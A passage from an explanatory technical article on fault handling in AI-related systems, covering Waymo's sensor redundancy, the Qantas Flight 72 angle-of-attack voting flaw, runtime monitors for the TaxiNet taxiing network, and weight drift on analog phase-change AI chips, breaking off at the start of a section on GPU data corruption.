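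Automatic correction can also make the alignment worse. *RLCNet* (2025) estimates the alignment of lidar, radar and camera while driving, with mean errors below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimetres. An error of 0.25 degrees still displaces an object at 50 metres by 0.22 metres. Such a method can improve an alignment that is off by 2 degrees, but could worsen one that is off by 0.1. Tahiraj and colleagues add that a fault inside the camera, such as a changed focal length, can lead the software to wrongly adjust the camera's position. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* therefore tests a module that applies a correction only when its confidence is high enough. This works only if that confidence is reliable.

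### How Waymo says it handles faults

Waymo operates driverless taxis, so no driver can take over when a sensor fails. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping fields of view all around the vehicle. If one camera fails, another sensor can cover at least part of the same area.

Waymo also tries to prevent faults. Waymo (2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating for winter weather, and Waymo (2026) describes cleaning systems built into the cameras to deal with raindrops, road grime and ice. According to Electrek, the sensors also have water-repellent coatings. The car still has to detect a lens that stays dirty after cleaning, and overlapping sensors could help. If the lidar detects a truck where the camera image is uniformly grey, something is probably covering the camera.

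Waymo says its cars have a secondary computer that is always running and is designed to bring the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the primary system. The cars also have a backup system for detecting and avoiding collisions. Fox News reports that, according to Waymo, a newer design has two computers that can each run the full workload and take over from the other. Waymo also says its cars have backup brakes, redundant steering and separate power sources.

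A second computer protects against a broken processor or power supply, but it doesn't help if both computers run the same network on the same misleading sensor data. The takeover also depends on detecting the failure, which is easy if the first computer stops responding and much harder if it calculates a wrong result without reporting an error. To stop safely, the car then has to find a free spot and drive to it with whatever sensors still work.

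All of these claims come from the company, including those that news outlets repeat, and they describe what the system is designed to do. To judge how well it works, an outside evaluator would need to know how often sensors and computers failed on the road, how many of those failures the car detected, and how many ended in a safe stop.

### One type of sensor or several

The first argument for using cameras alone is cost. Elon Musk has called lidars expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). Contrary Research, which writes for investors, puts Tesla's target cost for its driverless Cybercab at $30,000 and adds that Tesla avoids the expense of detailed maps. Lidar will always add some cost, but the price difference is probably shrinking. Electrek mentions industry-wide reductions in lidar costs over five years, and Waymo has cut the number of cameras per car from 29 to 13.

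Musk also argues that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", according to Electrek (2025), which is the same worry about conflicting readings as in his case against radar. The experiments partly support him. BEVFusion did worse than a camera-only network when its lidar failed, and misaligned sensors did worse than lidar alone. But MoME scored 42.5 without lidar, above the 34.9 of DETR3D, which uses only cameras, so a combined network doesn't have to fail this way.

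Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claims that cameras already provide enough information, so self-driving is an AI problem and not a sensor problem (quoted in Finviz, 2026). The table shows relevant results from Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, given as mAP at the highest of five simulated severity levels.

| Condition | DETR3D (cameras only) | CenterPoint (lidar only) | BEVFusion (MIT) | Grace-BEV |
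|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Sun glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Lidar helps most in glare and darkness, which hardly affect it. In the simulated snow, which corrupts both sensors, every network fails. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise found larger losses when both sensors were corrupted than when only one was. A second type of sensor therefore doesn't protect against a cause that affects both. At the second-highest snow level, the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 11.9 and BEVFusion, which combines both sensors, scored 7.0, so this time the cameras may have made the combined result worse.

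These results don't refute Elluswamy. The nuScenes training set contains less than four hours of driving, and Tesla can train on vastly more. DETR3D is also a weak representative of camera-only networks, and mAP rewards exact distances, which lidar measures well but a driver often doesn't need. The tests show that lidar adds a great deal to networks of this size, but not how good a camera-only system could become.

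According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone can roughly match a human driver but argues that their safety stops improving before it is good enough for a driverless service. He also says that the sensor types are complementary and "not backups to each other". The results above fit his view better than Waymo's own description of lidar and radar as redundancy for a camera with a limited view, because lidar can replace a camera for locating a car but not for reading a traffic light.

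Crash records are a poor test of how much lidar helps, because Tesla's and Waymo's cars also differ in software, maps and routes. Electrek (2026) calculates from Tesla's data that the company's camera-only robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Electrek often criticizes Tesla, and the figure doesn't show how many of the crashes lidar would have prevented. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that nobody can compare his company's system statistically with another because there are no comparable safety metrics. A fairer test would be to train the same driving software on the same recorded trips, once with lidar and once without.

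## Aircraft: voting between sensors and monitoring a neural network

Airliners usually combine sensor readings using fixed rules that engineers write, review and test, rather than learning from examples as the car networks in the previous section do. On October 7, 2008, one of these rules let one faulty unit out of three push a Qantas airliner's nose down in flight. The aircraft used no AI, but anyone who adds a voting rule or a monitor to a neural network could make the same kind of mistake.

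Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly dived, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 people seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

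### A false reading at the wrong moment

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's computers lower the nose when they receive a dangerously high value. Three units send this angle to the computers, each using its own sensor on the fuselage.

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the median of the three units, the kind of vote described in the first section. The angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. This common-cause failure occurred in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight-control design. Airbus then replaced the rule it had carried over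 from the A320.

The new rule used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with several protections:

1. The computers compared all three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over 1 second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
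3. At the end of the hold, they accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without checking it against sensor 3 and without limiting how far it could jump.
4. They then returned to normal operation, in which the average could change only gradually.

A lasting fault was harmless because the computers rejected the unit after 1 second and used sensor 3 in its place when the hold ended. A single brief spike was also harmless because it was over before the hold ended. But if a spike lasted less than 1 second and another was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second spike as a good reading. The table shows the values Airbus used to reproduce the first dive in a simulator.

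| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | False, then normal again | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | Normal | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The computers responded to the 26° value by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by 10°. Stall protection contributed 4° of this movement, and a correction for the nose's tendency to rise at high speed contributed the other 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

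An ordinary median would have ignored the fault, since the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and a correct third reading is about 2.3°. Airbus's newer rule fixed a weakness in its earlier one but introduced another that occurs more rarely.

Each flight-control computer calculates its commands in two separate channels and compares them. Shortly after the first dive began, this comparison detected a discrepancy and control passed to backup computers. The backup computers used the same rule, so new spikes from the same unit caused the second dive.

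### Why the safety assessment missed it

In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a dive that the pilots couldn't counteract. It identified one possible cause, two units giving wrong values at the same time, and estimated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered spikes and steadily rising values from one unit, and had concluded that the rule could handle any single-unit failure.

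Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. On Flight 72 they kept coming, and repeated spikes can get past this rule. Suppose that a unit sends a 0.4-second spike every 10 seconds on average, at random times. Each time a hold ends, there is about a 4% chance that another spike is in progress. Over two minutes, the chance that at least one false value gets through is more than one in three, compared with zero if there is only one spike per flight.

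Testing every possible pattern wasn't feasible. One sensor produces 50 readings in two seconds, and if each can be normal or false, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible patterns. A simulator that ran a million patterns a second would need 36 years, even if all the spikes were the same size. A mathematical proof that covers all patterns at once could have revealed the gap, but only if somebody had included repeated spikes among the faults.

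The faulty unit's self-test didn't detect the problem either. According to the ATSB, the unit's processor probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another and sent the result as valid data. None of the built-in tests checked the air data for this type of error. The unit worked normally after a restart, as is typical of an intermittent fault, and the investigators never established what had triggered the fault. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere was one possibility, but there was too little evidence to decide.

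This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB considers within the certification limits for an event of this severity, so the accident alone doesn't show that the rule was bad. But the assessment's conclusion about single-unit failures was wrong. The fault-handling rule itself had not been tested under some conditions, and a sensor fault produced those conditions in flight.

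Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for dealing with such a unit and later redesigned the rule. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, modified it to detect transmission errors better. Because engineers had written the rule, they could find the exact flaw, reproduce it and fix it. That would be much harder with a neural network, whose weights don't correspond to separate rules that an engineer can correct.

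### Corrupted data in the A320

Data can also go wrong inside a flight-control computer. Airbus (2025) announced in November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the A320 family's flight controls depend on. It asked airlines to install software or hardware protection immediately, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this mandatory with an emergency directive. The action potentially affected about 6,000 jets, according to *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025).

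The action followed an incident on a JetBlue A320. The Air Current reports, citing one unnamed person, that the aircraft suddenly lost altitude on October 30 and that at least 15 people were injured. A working paper from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, names a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer as a contributing factor. It describes the underlying weakness as a single event upset, in which radiation corrupts data in the computer. Airbus wrote only that radiation may do this, which leaves some doubt about what caused this drop. Voting between sensors wouldn't protect against such an error, because it can occur in the computer even when all the sensor readings are correct.

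### Steering an aircraft with a camera

TaxiNet is a research neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. It uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

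A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) gives it for a simulated Cessna 208B:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the sideways distance in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away, the steering angle is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which turns it firmly back. If the network gets the side wrong and reports p = −5, the angle is 3.7 − 4.4 = −0.7 degrees. The aircraft then hardly turns and continues towards the edge, even though the steering formula works as intended.

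In *SAVER*, the aircraft started from this position while random noise affected every pixel of the camera images. The researchers could not establish at least a 90% probability that it would be within 1 metre of the centreline after taxiing 100 metres.

### A network with monitors and a fallback

Nobody can test a network on every possible image, so Darren Cofer and his colleagues at Collins Aerospace tried to make its mistakes harmless. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design that works as follows:

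1. TaxiNet estimates the position from the camera image, and the controller steers accordingly.
2. Three monitors separately estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, using conventional algorithms.
3. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate.
4. A component called the contingency manager uses this estimate to check where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked now.
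5. The contingency manager then issues one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in charge, SLOW reduces the speed and HALT stops the aircraft.

Only the first step uses TaxiNet. The researchers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matches them. That proof covers only what is in the specifications, so it wouldn't rule out an oversight like the one on Flight 72.

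The predicted stopping point matters because an aircraft can be near the centreline when it is already too late to keep it on the runway. At 5 metres per second and with braking of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to stop. If its nose points 10 degrees away from the line, it moves another 1.1 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, the stopping distance is a quarter as long and the sideways movement is under 0.3 metres. SLOW therefore gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to produce a more certain result, often without a full stop that would make the aircraft an obstacle to others on the runway.

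The three monitors measure position in different ways. The preferred one adds up the velocity readings from GPS. The second uses conventional edge detection to look for the painted line in the camera image. The third adds up readings from acceleration sensors, and the selector uses it only if neither of the others is available.

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. If the velocity reading is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the position is wrong by 1 metre after 20 seconds. If the acceleration reading is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. The camera monitor therefore resets the GPS estimate whenever it finds the line, a form of calibration against a known reference.

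### What the tests showed

Cofer's team tested the design on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with deliberately poor networks. They trained one network only on morning images and used it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and used it at 12:00, so both faced light and shadows missing from their training. The morning network behaved unsafely without the monitors. In the runs with monitors, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the safe area. Collins Aerospace has published videos of the runs with and without the monitors.

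These tests support the basic idea, but they are only demonstrations. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, or how often the monitors intervened too late or stopped the aircraft needlessly. The defect was also in the network while the monitors were healthy, which is the easier case because the GPS monitor doesn't depend on light.

Cofer's slides don't include a harder test, which would disturb something that several components share. For example, the camera monitor could mistake the painted edge of the taxiway for the centreline and reset the GPS estimate to the wrong position. The GPS monitor would then agree with the camera monitor. If TaxiNet followed the same edge line, all three would agree while the aircraft was several metres off course.

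According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a monitor must meet a higher standard of assurance than the function it checks, and designers need evidence that no failure of the AI can also cause the monitor to fail. If the AI and the monitor share software that prepares their inputs, that software must meet the monitor's standard too. Tesla's visibility monitor would be hard to justify under these rules.

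Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS and a simple line detector measure the same quantity as TaxiNet. The aircraft probably still needs TaxiNet because steering along a line takes more precision than recognising when the aircraft is in danger of leaving the safe area, which is all the monitor has to do. For a network that recognises vehicles on the runway from camera images, there may be no second, simpler way to check whether the network is right.

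### Two ways to recognise an unfamiliar image

A fourth monitor in Cofer's design estimates whether the camera image resembles TaxiNet's training data. The result helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after a SLOW or HALT command.

The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it to rebuild ordinary images, so it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. The monitor raises an alarm if the reconstruction error, such as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, exceeds a threshold.

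*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested this method in a flight simulator. A network guided an aircraft along a runway, and the researchers darkened or blurred the camera images. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. Over 80% of the runs in which the monitor intervened would otherwise have ended in failure, defined as moving more than 6 metres from the centreline. That is a good rate of justified alarms, but it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor would miss. Darkness and blur are also favourable cases for the monitor because they change the whole image.

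The second method examines the network's internal features, the numbers that its later layers calculate from the image. The monitor stores the average μ and the usual spread σ of each feature h in the training data, and measures how far a new image is from them:

D = √( ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … )

If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a change of 1 gives a distance of 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. More elaborate versions account for features that vary together or measure the distance to the nearest training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies runtime monitors to camera-based landing, cites methods of both kinds.

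*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier version that uses a simpler distance. It records which units in a layer are active for each training image, and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from all the stored ones in more than a few units. On ordinary images of traffic signs, the monitor flagged 4.58% of inputs, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. In 10,000 images, this would mean about 250 justified alarms and 208 false ones, even though the network had learned from similar images. The percentages don't include any misclassified signs that the monitor missed.

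### Why a plausible image can pass both checks

Both methods measure whether an image is unusual, not whether the network's answer is wrong. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an image has 10,000 pixels, and the autoencoder is normally off by 0.05 per pixel. The average squared error is then 0.0025, and the developers set the alarm at twice that, 0.005. If darkness adds an error of about 0.3 to every pixel, the average rises to roughly 0.09 and the alarm goes off. If the centreline paint has worn away, only 50 pixels may be wrong, by 0.5 each, but the network needs those pixels to find the line. They add 50 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.00125 to the average, for a total of 0.00375, which is too low to set off the alarm.

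Monitoring internal features can fail for a different reason. If TaxiNet mistakes a dark seam in the concrete for the shadowed edge of the centreline, its later layers may calculate almost the same features as for a real line 2 metres to the left. The distance will then be small, because the training data contained many lines in that position. If the features are identical, no formula that uses only those features can distinguish the seam from the line.

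*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) provides some evidence that ordinary-looking scenes can be dangerous. The researchers simulated TaxiNet on three runways, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies. For each of the 12 combinations, they calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. They labelled the images from those positions as failures and trained a classifier to recognise them.

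Several of the images the classifier flagged contained ordinary runway markings. Presumably TaxiNet sometimes confused them with the centreline, though the flags don't prove this. One daytime image was dangerous, but a similar night-time image was safe because the runway lights helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. A monitor that treated darkness as the problem would have raised the alarm on the wrong image.

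Training a monitor on failures is therefore more directly useful than training it to recognise unfamiliar images, if the simulation includes the relevant failures. The classifier was trained on only three runways, so it could well miss a marking or seam on a fourth. The GPS monitor in Cofer's design can detect that the aircraft is 3 metres off the line without recognising the marking.

### What Europe's regulator proposes

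EASA's rules on machine learning in aviation are still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA wants to be able to extend the framework later to areas of aviation that the Act doesn't name. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area, such as aircraft certification.

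EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Developers would have to show that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which they designed it, and their evidence should include performance monitoring. EASA suggests authorities ask how an operator will detect and manage declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The summary doesn't prescribe a type of monitor or a maximum rate of missed faults.

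Christoph Torens and Siddhartha Gupta of the German Aerospace Center read the certification guidance as more specific than that. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), they list mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions and a check that those conditions match the training distribution. For TaxiNet, the first requirement could mean measuring visibility and daylight, and keeping the system from starting outside the approved range. The second resembles the familiarity checks above, so it could miss a worn centreline on a clear morning. Catching that would still require independent position measurements such as GPS.

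EASA also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. On Flight 72, for example, even experienced pilots could do nothing for the first 1.8 seconds.

In June 2026, EASA released another draft of its guidance, the first to cover advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A version of TaxiNet that taxied without a supervising pilot would probably belong in this category. The comment period on the draft ended on August 12, 2026.

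## Analog AI chips whose stored weights drift

An analog AI chip stores each of a neural network's weights as a physical property of a memory cell. This property changes slowly after the chip is programmed, so the network can give wrong answers even if its input is perfect.

### Multiplying with electric currents

Much of the research uses phase-change memory (PCM). Each PCM cell contains a material that conducts electricity well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered, as in glass. A short, strong current pulse melts part of the material, which then cools too quickly to crystallise. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* explains that another pulse can turn some of the glassy part back into crystal. The chip can therefore set a cell to almost any conductance (the current that flows per volt) within its range.

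The cells form a grid. The chip applies a layer's inputs as voltages to the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage. The currents from the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. If a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the wire carries 10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 microamperes. This is the weighted sum the network needs. Conductance can't be negative, so the chip typically uses two cells per weight and subtracts one current from the other. A converter turns the result into a digital number.

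A grid of 512 by 512 cells performs 262,144 multiplications at once without moving any weights. A digital processor usually has to fetch the weights from memory, which can take more energy than the arithmetic, according to *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026). The paper cites projections that analog chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 graphics processor, for models that fit on the chip.

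PCM chips for AI are still mainly research devices. IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five copies of one chip, but the chip lacked the digital processing cores that a marketable product would need (*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*). Another chip, with 64 cores, calculates with an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits, or about 8 to 16 distinct levels, according to *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) still describes the field as a research effort and names drift as one of the limits on precision.

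### The drift law

The glassy part of a cell slowly settles after programming and conducts less. The usual formula for this is

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t is the time since programming, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and G(t) and G(t₀) are the conductances at those times. The drift exponent ν determines how fast the conductance falls. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues measured an average ν of about 0.06 in their cells in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020).

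With ν = 0.05, the conductance falls by 11% each time t grows tenfold, because 10^(−0.05) = 0.89. A cell therefore loses the same fraction between 25 and 250 seconds as between one month and ten. Half the conductance remains when t/t₀ reaches one million, because 10^(−0.3) = 0.50. If the first measurement was taken 25 seconds after programming, this takes about nine and a half months.

This drift is more regular than that of gas sensors, for which researchers have no reliable law, but the exponent ν differs from cell to cell. At t/t₀ = one million, a cell with ν = 0.04 keeps 58% of its conductance and a cell with ν = 0.06 keeps 44%. If the chip doubles every output to correct for the average loss, the first weight is 15% too large and the second is 13% too small. One common factor would be enough only if every cell had the same exponent, as *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based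 deep neural networks* points out, and even then it would amplify background noise along with the signal.

Even a uniform loss of conductance can ruin the network, because the numbers stored in its digital parts don't shrink. Many layers subtract a stored average from each column's result and then replace negative values with zero. If the result is 10 and the stored average is 8, the layer passes on 2. After a 20% loss, the result is 8 and the layer passes on 0. The chip raises no error, because it has carried out every step as designed.

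### A self-test that also repairs

Global drift compensation corrects the average loss. In the version that Joshi and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. After programming, the chip's control system calculates the total current that the cells should produce at a fixed test voltage, and stores this number in digital memory.
2. Later, when the chip is idle, it applies the test voltage to all the rows and adds up the currents from the columns.
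3. It divides the measured total by the stored one. If the stored total is 1,000 and the new one is 620, the ratio is 0.62.
4. Until the next test, it divides every output of that grid by 0.62, which makes the outputs about 1.6 times as large.

This periodic self-test also provides the correction for the drift. It needs no technician and no estimate of ν or the time since programming. Its only reference is a voltage, which is much easier to supply than known gases or confirmed cancers.

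Positive and negative weights could cancel out in the total and hide a change. Joshi and colleagues avoided this by adding up the cells' currents before subtracting one cell's current from the other's in each pair. The method in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* instead runs a few known inputs through the grid and adds up the absolute values of the outputs.

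Measuring a grid's total conductance is a poor way to find a single bad cell. If the cells of a 512-by-512 grid average 5 microsiemens and one is stuck at 25, the total rises by 20 / (262,144 × 5), or 0.0015%, which is far too little to notice.

### Accuracy over one day

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on a prototype IBM chip with ResNet-32, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. They stored each of its 361,722 weights in two cells and read the conductances repeatedly for a day. A computer then ran the network with the measured values, so the experiment included real drift but not every error that can occur when a chip does the calculations itself.

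| Correction | Time since programming | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 seconds | 93.75 |
| None | About 1,000 seconds | 10 |
| Global drift compensation | Up to 1 day | Above 92.6 |
| Recalculated averages | Up to 1 day | Above 93.5 |
| Original network in software | – | 93.87 |

Without correction, the network's accuracy fell to chance within about 17 minutes, although the average cell had lost only about 20% of its conductance by then (40^(−0.06) = 0.80). With global compensation, accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point in a day, even though the drift law implies an average conductance loss of 39% over that time.

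The method in the fourth row corrects some of the differences between cells. The researchers ran 2,600 training images through the network and recalculated the average and spread that each layer uses to normalise its results. This adjusts each column separately instead of the whole grid at once, but the chip needs extra memory for the images. Joshi and colleagues extrapolated with a model of the cells and estimated that after a year this method would be 1.8 points more accurate than global compensation.

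Both corrections go out of date. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, a larger image classifier's accuracy had fallen to 7.2% five days after its averages were recalculated for the only time, one second after programming. The drift law implies that a chip should test itself often at first and can wait longer between tests as it ages.

### Training with simulated noise

Besides drift, the weights have random errors, because programming a cell is inexact and its conductance fluctuates from one reading to the next. Researchers can't subtract these errors in advance, so they train the network to tolerate them, a method called noise-aware or hardware-aware training.

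Joshi and colleagues started with an ordinary trained network and continued training it. At each step they added new random errors to the weights, with a typical size of 3.8% of the layer's largest weight, and calculated the network's answers with these noisy weights. They then used the mistakes in those answers to adjust the clean weights. Over many steps, this favours weights that still give the right answer when they are slightly wrong.

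Suppose a network scores the correct category 1 point above the runner-up, and errors in the weights shift this lead with a standard deviation of 1 point. The network will choose wrongly about 16% of the time. If training raises the lead to 3 points, the error rate falls to about 0.1%. Ordinary training favors a wide lead less strongly because it doesn't include the weight errors.

The researchers also limited the largest weights. The largest weight in a layer takes up the cell's full conductance range, so one extreme value squeezes the others into a small part of that range, where errors matter more. In a simulation of a larger network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, training with noise raised accuracy on PCM by about 6 percentage points over ordinary training.

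### Language models on simulated chips

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, applied this approach to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The team, mostly from IBM, had each model generate 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained a copy of it with noisy weights to match the original's predictions. Training the Phi-3-mini copy took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors.

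They tested the models in simulation, using programming errors measured on IBM's 64-core chip. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across nine benchmarks and the percentage for one of them, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Original, no noise | Original, with noise | Noise-trained, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, nine benchmarks | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
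| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, nine benchmarks | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

Training recovered about half of the average loss. The comparison slightly understates its benefit, because the last column, unlike the middle one, includes the effect of rounding inputs and outputs to 8 bits.

The original Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score also varied by about 8 points either way from one simulated programming to the next, compared with about 1 point after noise training. Two chips programmed with the original model could therefore perform noticeably differently, and one chip's test score would be a poor predictor of the other's.

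Noise can affect safety behaviour too. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of a set of harmful requests without noise and 73.3% on average with it, while the noise-trained version's refusal rate hardly changed. Llama-3.2-1B refused slightly more with noise, so noise doesn't always make a model less safe.

These figures don't include drift. Büchel and colleagues tested drift separately on two benchmarks and report that the noise-trained model was significantly more robust than the original.

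Büchel and colleagues argue that noise-aware training is essential because calibration can't remove random errors. Karfakis and Gupta reached nearly the same accuracy without training by changing how the chip stores the weights. Suppose a grid's only large weight is an 8, next to a 0 in the neighbouring column. The chip can store 5.7 in both columns instead. Digital circuits then add the two outputs and divide by √2 to recover the result for 8, and subtract them to recover the result for 0. The largest stored value is now 5.7, so every weight in the grid can use about 40% more conductance, and the same physical error affects the results less. The actual method mixes many columns and rows at once.

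In a simulation of IBM's setting, this method scored 78.4% on Phi-3-mini, compared with 79.7% for IBM's noise-trained version and 72.9% for the unmodified model. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 42.8%, compared with 45.5% and 36.4% respectively. Noise training was 1.3 to 2.7 points more accurate, which may not be enough to justify its cost.

Karfakis and Gupta also simulated drift in larger models. One day after programming, on a chip with a different kind of memory called ReRAM, the unmodified 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 27.0%, close to guessing on these multiple-choice tests. With their method it scored 72.2%, compared with 74.4% on a digital computer. The gap between the corrected and digital scores was larger for smaller language models.

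Another approach leaves the analog weights unchanged and trains small digital add-ons. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised the accuracy of a simulated analog Llama 3.1 8B from 37.98% to 70.74%. The digital model also improved with similar training, so the gap between the two shrank only from nearly 30 points to about 15. Roughly half of the analog model's gain therefore probably came from learning the task rather than adapting to the hardware. The add-ons slow each layer by about 4%, according to the journal version by Li (2026).

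### Errors that remain

**Differences between cells.** The errors that remain after the chip corrects the average drift behave like a random walk, according to *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*. Some weights move up and others down, so no common factor can correct them. Reprogramming the cells resets the drift but takes the chip out of service. *Impact of phase change memory drift on energy efficiency* describes another approach, a conducting liner beside the glassy material in each cell, which reduces drift but also affects the range of usable conductances. With two pairs of these cells per weight, the language model BERT could lose very little accuracy to drift.

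Conductance also depends on temperature, which can change much faster than an old cell drifts. If a chip in a car calibrates itself on a cold morning, the correction may be wrong by noon. Joshi and colleagues call temperature a critical issue and expect their two corrections to help, but they used the corrections only against drift. The chip would at least have to repeat the calibration whenever its temperature changed.

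**Failed cells.** In the 2020 experiment, 0.9% of the cells that should have received a non-zero conductance (up to about 3,300 cells) didn't reach their target. The network still scored 93.75%, and further simulations suggested that noise training helps it tolerate stuck cells. But neither correction repairs an individual cell, and the global correction can't detect one that has failed, as the example above shows.

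A chip that already stores labelled images for recalibration could also check how many of them it classifies correctly. With 2,600 images and an accuracy near 93.5%, chance moves the score by about half a percentage point, so a drop of 2 points would be easy to distinguish from chance. The chip would have to compare the result with its score just after programming, because networks usually do better on training images than on new ones.

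## Defective GPUs in large training clusters

Most AI systems run on digital chips. The weights stored on these chips don't drift, but the circuits wear out and can then cause silent data corruption. This is a problem for companies that train large language models, because training uses thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations) for weeks or months.

### Why a rare fault becomes routine

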